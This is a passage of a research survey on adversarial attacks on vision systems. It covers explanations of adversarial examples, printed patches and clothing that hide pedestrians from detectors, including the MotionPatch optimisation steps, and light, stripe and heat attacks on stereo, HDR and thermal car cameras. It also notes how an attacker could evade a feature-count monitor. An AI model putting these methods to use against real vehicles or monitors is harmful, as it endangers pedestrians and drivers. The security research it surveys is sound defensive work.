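Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The strongest evidence is the 43.7% in the last row. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call every real dog a cat and score below chance. The network that scored 43.7% must therefore have learned about cats from the small changes.

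Adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a set of images with fixed wrong labels, which they had made using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

### Objections to the experiment

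The online journal Distill published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a small change can also slightly strengthen a robust feature, and that a network could learn from this weak signal when the labels are random. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label set, so leakage explains part of that result. It reached only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-label set, and Goh accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the accuracy there.

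*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the correct answer. These changes fooled their target in 98.6% of attempts but made a newly trained network output the same wrong label in only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD). When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, because it had learned from the visible shapes.

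In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had claimed only that fixing bugs would not remove the weakness, because attackers could still exploit useful features. They also noted that the examples a new network learned nothing from were the ones that did not transfer, as their account predicts. Examples based on shared features therefore matter most to an attacker who cannot see the target model.

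The features account implies that developers could reduce the weakness by preventing models from using fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues did this indirectly by altering the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Discarding the other features probably sacrifices some accuracy, because they help to classify ordinary images.

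### Too little data

Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, failed under changes of 0.01. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting noise in a limited sample.

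Limited data can cause the same problem even when every label is correct. Suppose each of 3,072 inputs averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 4. A learner uses the values from one example of the first class as its weights. Each weight is unreliable, but the errors mostly cancel across all the inputs. A new example of the first class scores about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 940, so the learner is right more than 99.9% of the time.

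An attacker who can change each input by 0.5, an eighth of the noise, moves every input against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by about 5,050, to roughly −1,980, and changes the label, because the errors in the weights now add up rather than cancelling. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the weights become accurate, the attack lowers the score by only about 1,540, and the label does not change.

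Schmidt and colleagues analysed data of this type in 2018. According to Salvatore and colleagues, they found that robust learning needs much more data than ordinary learning, and that the difference grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

More data should therefore remove the weakness, at least in this model. But training on more images has not made real networks robust, as the attacks on GPT-6 Astra and other commercial models show. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* offers a possible reason. A robust classifier might be learnable from the available data but take an impractical amount of computation to find.

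Scarce data also doesn't explain why attacks transfer between models with different training sets. In the example, a second model trained on a different example would have different errors in its weights, and the same attack would lower its score by only about 300.

### Features that share storage

Two recent studies look for the cause in how networks store information. Inside a network, each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent many more features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it then also picks up part of the others:

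reading of j = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. In an ordinary image few features are active, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap the "stop sign" direction by −0.1, raising each feature by 0.05 lowers the reading for "stop sign" by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but the overlaps also show which directions the attacker should use.

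Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks that had to represent many classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the representations overlapped. The changes that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

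The small networks also reproduced the transfer of attacks from one network to another. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When patterns in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. When ten classes were represented by only two numbers, the overlaps accurately predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not its only cause.

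Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main reason trained models respond to such small changes. They found that training small networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, and saw indirect signs of the same effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They could not change superposition in ResNet-18 directly to test whether its robustness changed. If they are right, removing the weakness would reduce what a network of a given size can do, because superposition lets it do the work of a much larger one.

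### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues instead argue that a small change is enough because the region of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends in nearly every direction, and so passes close to every image. They started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. For a standard network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10.

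Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, but the figure for even the best was about 250. Salvatore and colleagues infer that robustness requires regions as narrow as those that people recognise, and that training could in principle produce them.

The measurement is partly circular. Random noise varies in every direction, and if it needs only a slight adjustment to make a network confident, the adjusted images will still vary in nearly every direction. A high figure may therefore be just another sign that the network is easy to fool. The account also does little to explain why two networks would fail on the same image.

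### Whether the same changes sway people

If attacks exploit real patterns in photographs, people might respond to them too. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which labels a machine had given to manipulated images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that people guessed correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images. But many of the manipulations were easy to see, so people may have been reasoning about the machine without being influenced themselves.

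*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with much smaller changes. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, one version of an omelette photograph was changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Their answers shifted with the question, so they were not just choosing the more distorted picture.

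With changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 256, people chose the version that the attack favoured in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. A network that was not used to compute the changes chose that version in 85.3% of trials. When people had to name what a single image showed, they made few errors even with changes of up to 16 levels.

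The result supports the view that some adversarial changes carry real information about the target class, which people also detect but give far less weight. It doesn't show that a person would mistake an altered stop sign for another sign.

Attacks on more robust models can have a stronger effect on what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes of up to 8 levels that made a classifier label a house "road", and most people who saw the altered picture agreed with the label. Such a picture is no longer an adversarial example, but standard benchmarks would count it as a successful attack.

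### What the explanations imply for detection

The features account gives reason to doubt that defenders can detect attacks by looking for unusual signals inside the network. An altered stop sign may activate the same features that the network uses to recognise real speed limit signs, so its internal signals need not look abnormal.

Superposition leaves more room for detection, because an attack may activate ordinary features in combinations that real images rarely produce. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in the last stage of ResNet-18. Unaltered images activated 126 on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351, but images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. A monitor that counted features could therefore catch the PGD images and miss those from the one-step attack. Neither attack was designed to keep the count low, but an attacker who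 knew about the monitor could add the count to the loss and search for changes that fool the network while keeping the count normal.

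## Printed patches and painted objects that keep working in front of a camera

The attacks described so far change pixel values directly in an image file. An attacker at the roadside has to print the change on paper or cloth, or paint it on an object, and a camera then captures it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and sunlight, shadow and haze alter the colours further. The lens blurs fine detail, the sensor adds noise, and compression discards small differences between neighbouring pixels. These distortions may erase a change of only a few brightness levels per pixel.

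### Photographs of printed attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how many such changes survive. They printed attacked photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and used software to straighten and crop each picture. One test used only images that Inception v3, a standard image classifier, labelled correctly before the attack and mislabelled with high confidence after it. The table gives the share of these images that the classifier labelled correctly again after they were printed and photographed.

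| Attack | Changes up to 16 levels | Changes up to 2 levels |
|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 5.1% | 49.5% |
| Several small steps | 60.0% | 80.8% |
| Several small steps towards the least likely label | 87.5% | 93.1% |

The multi-step attacks, which are stronger on image files, did worse than the one-step attack when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think the extra steps fit the change to exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. They also used a computer to apply distortions one at a time. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label in fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary multi-step examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it in as many as 80% to 90% of the multi-step examples.

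These conditions were easy for the attacker because the phone pointed almost straight at the page in ordinary indoor light. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the prints seemed to work only when lighting, distance and angle varied little.

A faint change can survive printing and photography if the attacker designs it for a particular printer and camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an attack that accounted for both steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The test covered only six images, and software again straightened each photograph, which removes most effects of distance and angle.

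Those effects are large on a road. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain that neighbouring colours mix as a pattern shrinks in the picture. For example, a pattern 30 centimetres wide might span 300 pixels at one metre, 30 pixels at ten metres and 10 pixels at thirty. If it has black and white stripes one centimetre wide, each stripe is ten pixels wide at one metre and one pixel wide at ten metres. At thirty metres, each pixel averages three stripes, and the pattern turns into shades of grey. Turning the surface 60 degrees away from the camera also halves its apparent width.

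### How an attacker computes a patch

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by as much as they liked, whereas Kurakin and colleagues made slight changes across the whole image. An adversarial patch uses the same approach as the frames, so its colours can differ by far more than the printer and camera distort them.

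The attacker still has to find a pattern that works in many pictures. For a patch that hides a person from a detector, the usual calculation is:

minimise over p: E[ D(A(x, p, t)) ] + α · TV(p) + β · NPS(p)

Here p is the patch, x is a picture of a scene, and t is a transformation such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. A(x, p, t) is the picture with the transformed patch placed in it. D is the detector's highest confidence that a person is present, and E is the average over many scenes and transformations. To make a classifier output a chosen label instead, the attacker replaces D with the classifier's loss for that label.

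*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced averaging over transformations under the name expectation over transformation. At each step the attacker draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and follows the average gradient. Suppose brightening one spot on the patch lowers the detector's confidence by 0.03 at 5 metres, but raises it by 0.01 at 10 metres and by 0.05 at 20. An attack computed only for 5 metres brightens the spot. Expectation over transformation darkens it, because brightening raises the confidence by 0.01 on average over the three distances.

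Sharif and colleagues introduced the other two terms. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σᵢⱼ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The term therefore favours larger areas of similar colour, which blur less at a distance. NPS, the non-printability score, is commonly the sum of each pixel's distance to the nearest colour the printer can produce. It keeps the calculation from relying on colours that would print differently. The weights α and β set how much smoothness and printability matter relative to hiding the person.

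In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared how much each of these parts contributes. They computed patches from a single view of an object, then rendered the patched object from many other positions. Without expectation over transformation, the patches almost never worked away from the original view. Transformations of size, position and perspective accounted for most of the improvement, while training on blur, noise and compression alone gave almost none. Smoothness helped a little, and the printability term made no consistent difference. The patches were rendered rather than printed, so this comparison could not show the main benefit of printable colours.

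### The 2017 dispute about moving cars

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car would misread an altered stop sign only within a small range of distances. They reasoned that the car would read the sign correctly in its other frames, so its controller would make the right decision most of the time. They computed changes to photographs of stop signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those changed by a multi-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

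The attack had no measurable effect at the longer distance, but the detector missed most unaltered signs there too, so any effect would have been hard to see. Distance did not weaken the attack with another set of prints, which Lu and colleagues had computed with the fast gradient sign method against a traffic-sign classifier. YOLO found 47% of these at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, where it found 30% of unaltered signs. Their pattern was coarser, so more of it remained visible from further away. None of the attacks had used expectation over transformation.

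Researchers at OpenAI replied with a picture of a cat that a classifier mislabelled at many sizes. Athalye and colleagues then moved from flat pictures to solid objects, computing a colour pattern for a model turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle from any side. Each step of the calculation averaged over 40 rendered views with different distances, positions and lighting. The calculation also allowed for camera noise and errors in the 3D printer's colours. In 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. With a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, the attack succeeded in 59 of 100. Athalye and colleagues also found that an object generally needs a larger, more visible change to work across more kinds of view.

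In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier then output the label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), they decided where to put the stickers by running an attack that favours changing few pixels, to see where changes had the most effect, and then computed the colours for those areas.

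Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each frame to the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removed most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign in the whole picture, and it can also use the surroundings. Its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place within them each time. Lu and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of a physical pattern that could fool a detector, though they did not rule one out.

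Such evidence appeared within two months, when the same group reported patterns that did fool detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017). Eykholt and colleagues published their own physical attack on detectors in 2018. The distinction between classifiers and detectors still matters, because an attack's success rate on cropped signs shows little about how well it works against a system that has to find the sign first.

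### Patches that work in any scene

The earlier stickers were made for one sign, whereas *Adversarial Patch* (Brown and colleagues, December 2017) described a patch designed for any scene. To make it, they averaged over many background pictures as well as over positions, sizes and rotations. In their best-known example, they placed a round sticker on a table beside a banana, without touching or covering it, and the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A classifier outputs one label for the whole picture, so a patch can succeed by providing stronger evidence than anything else in view.

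A detector reports every object separately, so a patch that hides a person has to suppress the boxes around that person. Thys and colleagues did this in 2019 with a printed square that a person holds or wears. Most later work followed their calculation, given above. Bagley and colleagues tested the Thys patch by pasting it into photographs of people and measuring average precision, which is highest when a detector finds every person and reports nothing else. The patch lowered YOLOv2's score from 100 to 25, while a patch of random pixels lowered it only to 92.

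Bagley and colleagues also tested patches in a laboratory on life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities, using a screen to show each patch in the same place. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the horizontal angle up to 45 degrees to each side. The patches generally had less effect at longer distances, but their effect jumped unexpectedly at some distances, and they sometimes worked at extreme angles. On real people who moved and turned, the patches hid the person only some of the time. Patches computed on YOLOv2 transferred so poorly to other detectors in physical tests that Bagley and colleagues did not report the figures.

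Passers-by may notice a garish square, so other researchers look for patches that resemble ordinary pictures. In 2021, Hu and colleagues searched only among pictures that an image generator can produce. This gives the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, but two 2026 studies reached opposite results when comparing the Hu patch with the Thys patch. The Hu patch was much less effective than the Thys patch in tests that pasted them into images of road and household objects. But on simulated walking people, the Hu patch succeeded in 52% of attempts and the Thys patch in 40%.

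Concealment also affects where a patch can go on a traffic sign. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, point out that the most effective patches tend to cover the numbers or symbols that drivers look at. They therefore confined their patches to the sign's edge and matched them to its colours, and report success rates above 90% in the best cases. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a text-to-image generator for an appearing attack, making pictures that people find harmless but a sign-recognition system detects as a real sign. They report an average physical success rate of 83.3%.

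### One patch against several detectors

An attacker who cannot see the target's parameters can compute the patch on several surrogate detectors at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvAD, a method that computes one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which find objects in different ways, and adjusts each detector's weight in the loss as it runs. AdvAD also sometimes blanks out a random part of the patch so the attack does not depend on any one area.

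The table gives mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over all object types, on a standard set of everyday photographs. A lower score means a stronger attack. SSD is the only one of the three detectors that AdvAD did not use to compute the patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Natural-looking (Hu) | 42.7 | 39.8 | 45.7 |
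| Thys | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

The white patch is a useful control because any patch covers part of the object. Compared with the white patch, AdvAD lowered SSD's score by 20 points, and the Thys patch, computed on YOLOv5 alone, lowered it by about 15. The second surrogate therefore helped, but one surrogate was enough for most of the transfer. Adding SSD itself as a third surrogate lowered SSD's score only from 32.1 to 30.7.

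The adjustable weights contributed very little, since removing them raised each of the three scores by less than half a point. Removing the smoothness term raised Faster R-CNN's score more, from 29.3 to 37.8. Zhu and colleagues also show example pictures from a driving simulator and of printed patches on vehicles and people, but give no success rates for either. The scores therefore support transfer between detectors in image files, but don't show how often it works on the road.

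### Success by distance, angle and movement

Many studies estimate how well a patch will work in the physical world by digitally pasting it into photographs and tilting or shrinking it. Yuan and Zhang checked this method against printed patches. They attached patches to seven objects, including three traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. Each photograph counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the classifier output the attacker's chosen label.

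| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% |

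The averages in the last row are close, but individual conditions show large errors in both directions. At close range and a steep angle, pasting predicted success in three in five attempts, but the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that the pasted patch kept too much of its front-facing appearance. Beyond three metres, pasting underestimated how often the attack succeeded. The 66.9% at one to three metres does not fit the general pattern, but with only seven objects, a few of them may account for it.

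Yuan and Zhang also placed patches on traffic signs in computer reconstructions of 28 real driving scenes. A car passes a sign on one side, so moving the camera one way reduced the patches' success more than moving it the other. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

Patches on people also become less effective at an angle. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best when the person faced the camera and less well at 30 degrees to either side.

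Movement weakens them further, because walking bends the cloth and swinging arms cover parts of the pattern. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports detection rates for people in clothing with older adversarial patterns. The detector found a person wearing one pattern from 2022 in 8% of cases when they stood still, 53% when they walked and 61% when they swung their arms. It always found a person in ordinary clothing. A test on a standing person would therefore suggest that the pattern makes its wearer nearly invisible, although with a camera running at 20 frames a second, the detector would find the same person about ten times a second while they walked. Whether a car then brakes depends on its tracker and planner.

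### MotionPatch: a pattern computed for people in motion

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPatch*, addressed this weakness by including movement in the calculation. The method computes a pattern for a person's clothes, covering the torso, sleeves and trousers, as follows:

1. Software reconstructs 70 street scenes in three dimensions from the camera and laser recordings of Waymo, a self-driving car company. It can then render each street at any moment of the recording from five cameras on the car.
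2. It places animated people in the streets along paths drawn by hand. There are 14 figures, which perform movements taken from recordings of 38 human actions.
3. For each pixel, it compares the distance to the person with the distance to the street scene and keeps the nearer surface. A parked car in front of the person therefore hides the legs.
4. It adjusts the brightness and colour of the person to the scene. At night it treats bright spots in the picture as lamps and lights the person from their direction.
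5. It passes the rendered frames to a detector and changes the pattern to lower a loss.

The loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ · L_det + λ₂ · L_cont + λ₃ · L_TV

L_det is the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the person, added up over frames. L_TV is a smoothness term like the one above. L_cont penalises flicker, meaning changes in the detection score d between consecutive frames:

L_cont = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σₜ |dₜ₊₁ − dₜ|

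where T is the number of frames. Suppose that the scores in three frames are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the detector reports a person above 0.5. The average is only 0.3, but the person is visible in the middle frame. The flicker penalty is (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45. Three frames at 0.3 have the same average, no penalty and no detection. The calculation holds the lower score of each pair fixed, so it can reduce the penalty only by lowering the peak and never by making the person easier to detect in the other frames.

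Wang, Long and colleagues compared the pattern with 14 older attacks in reconstructed streets that the calculation had not used. The table gives MotionPatch's success rate against each detector, then the best rate among the older attacks. Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 are collections of driving recordings.

| Streets from | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 85% / 67% | 69% / 59% | 80% / 63% |
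| nuScenes | 97% / 50% | 80% / 22% | 92% / 39% |
| Argoverse 2 | 60% / 46% | 34% / 38% | 60% / 57% |

MotionPatch succeeded in 72.9% of attempts on average, compared with 43.6% for the best single older attack and 23.5% for the Thys patch. It had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained in the same kind of simulated street as the test. Its lead was smallest on Argoverse 2, where it was ahead by 14 points on YOLOv5 and 3 on Deformable DETR but did worse than an older attack on Faster R-CNN.

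Removing parts of the method one at a time lowered its success rate on the Waymo streets with YOLOv5. The rate fell from 85% to 60% without movement, 62% without the reconstructed street, 71% without the lighting adjustment and 75% without the flicker penalty. Movement mattered most, which fits the results of *AdvSerial*.

In the simulation, the pattern also worked at nearly every distance and viewing angle, though slightly less well from the side. Its success rate approached 100% at 25 metres, while the older attacks stayed below 70%. Part of that success may come from the person's small size in the picture, since detectors often miss distant people anyway.

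Wang, Long and colleagues also tested the pattern computed on YOLOv5 against 15 other models. It succeeded in 79% of attempts on YOLOv8, a later model of the same family, but in only 36% on RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. On four models that find objects from a written request, it succeeded in 29% of attempts on average, compared with 15% for the best older patch. The transfer rates for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR are identical, to two decimal places, to the rates reported for patterns computed on those detectors, so one of the two sets of figures is probably mislabelled. The evidence for transfer is therefore stronger for the other models.

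In the physical trials, researchers filmed a walking pedestrian and measured the share of frames in which YOLOv5 detected the person. In daylight this share was 7.5% with MotionPatch and above 20% with every older attack. In near-darkness it rose to 25.4% with MotionPatch, compared with 55.7% for the next-best attack. The pattern also suppressed detection when objects hid part of the pedestrian. Even in these white-box tests, a detector using a camera at 20 frames a second would still find the person in about five frames a second at night.

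Results for older attacks also depend heavily on the conditions of the trial. The detector found a walking person wearing AdvReal, a clothing pattern computed with 3D rendering, in 57% of cases in *AdvSerial* and in 94% of daylight frames in the MotionPatch trials.

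## Attacks on the sensor with light, heat, tape and repeating patterns

A printed patch works by fooling the model that interprets an image. An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the sensor is turning light, heat or laser echoes into numbers. Every sensor relies on assumptions, such as that the lighting stays the same for a few hundredths of a second. If an attacker breaks one, even a model that makes no mistakes receives a wrong measurement. These attacks often require no gradients, surrogate model or other machine learning.

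### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures. For each point in the left picture, software searches the same row of the right picture for the best match. The shift d, in pixels, gives the distance Z:

Z = f · B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 840 and B = 0.1 metres, an object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

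The search assumes that each point has one clear best match. Stripes break this assumption, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains with a matching cost C, which is lowest where the two pictures agree best. If the stripes repeat every s pixels, then for any whole number n

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well as the true shift of 12, and would put the object at 10.5 and 5.25 metres respectively. As a car approaches, the stripe spacing and the true shift grow in the same proportion, so the false match that gave 10.5 metres keeps placing the object at 1.5 times its true distance.

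*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can finely control this error with simple repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. At 30 miles per hour, a 20-metre error exceeds a car's braking distance. Two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks had the same weakness.

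In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second, or about ten camera frames, triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. Hiding a pedestrian requires suppressing detections for much longer. The evidence for speeds up to 40 km/h comes from a simulator. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. A small pattern can be enough, and striped fences can cause the same error with no attacker present.

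Repetition alone does not always work. In *DepthVanish*, a patch that simply repeated a pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres at a true distance of 7 metres, so the researchers optimised the intervals in the pattern. This may be compatible with the findings of Bhupathiraju and colleagues, because repetition creates several plausible matches without determining which one the software picks. They attribute their control over the result to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for calibration.

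The researchers found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores of the candidate matches to detect the attack. An ordinary surface should give one match that scores well above the rest, while a repeating pattern gives several with nearly equal scores. Software can then suppress the false depth, but it may have no reliable distance for that surface, so the car still needs another way to measure it.

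Strong light can also cause false matches. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how bright beams and their lens flare appear in both pictures of a stereo camera. The software wrongly matches them as one object and reports an obstacle close by.

### Pulsed light and cameras that merge exposures

Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merge them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. The merging software is designed for lighting that stays steady throughout, so that an exposure eight times as long collects eight times as much light. A flash that falls mostly within one exposure changes this ratio.

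In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed light at seven cameras in a dimly lit room. To separate the effect of timing from ordinary dazzle, they also tested steady light of matched brightness and flashes at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50% of frames were at least 80% darker under attack than under steady light, as were 34% on a Wyze security camera. Most of the other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in parts of the scene.

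The darkening rates overstate the effect because they compare attacked frames with frames brightened by steady light. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack. A frame as bright as the unlit scene would therefore count as 84% darker. The attack light still left the picture slightly darker than no added light did. The camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty trials with steady or random light.

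One camera in the test did not merge exposures, yet 27% to 30% of its frames were at least 50% darker than in the comparisons, so something other than exposure merging must cause some of the disturbance.

An eighth camera was in a device running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car. The attack darkened the area around a traffic cone by at least 50% in 23% of frames. Openpilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it, but it displayed neither during the attack. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal decisions, so the test does not show whether a moving car would have hit the cone.

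The attack needs darkness, a short distance and a light aimed almost straight at the lens. In simulation, it changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8% in daylight, and its effect at night dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. Cameras that record bright and dark areas at the same moment should be much less vulnerable. For other cameras, Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure with abnormal brightness before merging the rest. This method caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%, but they tested it only with light added to the longest of three exposures.

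### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, which makes pedestrians visible at night and in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues examined three such cameras in *The Heat is On* and found three assumptions that an ordinary heat source can break.

The first concerns contrast. The sensor distinguishes thousands of heat levels, but the detector receives a picture with only 256. Simple processing spreads the range from the coldest value in the scene to the hottest evenly over those 256 levels:

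I′ = 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Suppose a scene's readings range from 1,000 to 3,000, with a pedestrian at 2,500 against a background of 2,000. The pedestrian is then 64 levels brighter than the background. Adding a heat source with a reading of 15,000 anywhere in the picture shrinks the difference to 9 levels. Automotive cameras use more elaborate processing to preserve contrast, but this processing behaves like the simple formula in scenes with widely varied temperatures. In three collections of thermal images, between 19% and 61% of scenes met this condition at one typical setting.

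A second assumption is that a stationary hot spot is sensor drift. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so every few minutes the camera estimates a correction for each pixel from recent images and subtracts any hot spot that has stayed in place. If the heat source then disappears, the subtraction leaves a dark mark in the shape of the source until the next calibration. A detector can report a person-shaped mark as a pedestrian minutes after the attacker has left.

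The table gives results from a car driving at 40 km/h, as shares of images. The ranges cover three detectors.

| Thermal camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

In the missed-pedestrian tests, the heat source was beside the person. The researchers had adjusted the FLIR Boson in earlier outdoor tests to behave like the simple formula, so its 100% miss rate may be a favourable case for the attacker. The XK-C130 uses its manufacturer's contrast processing, which probably explains its lower miss rate. To leave a false pedestrian, the source had to be between half a metre and three metres from the camera around the time of a calibration, which would be difficult except in stationary traffic.

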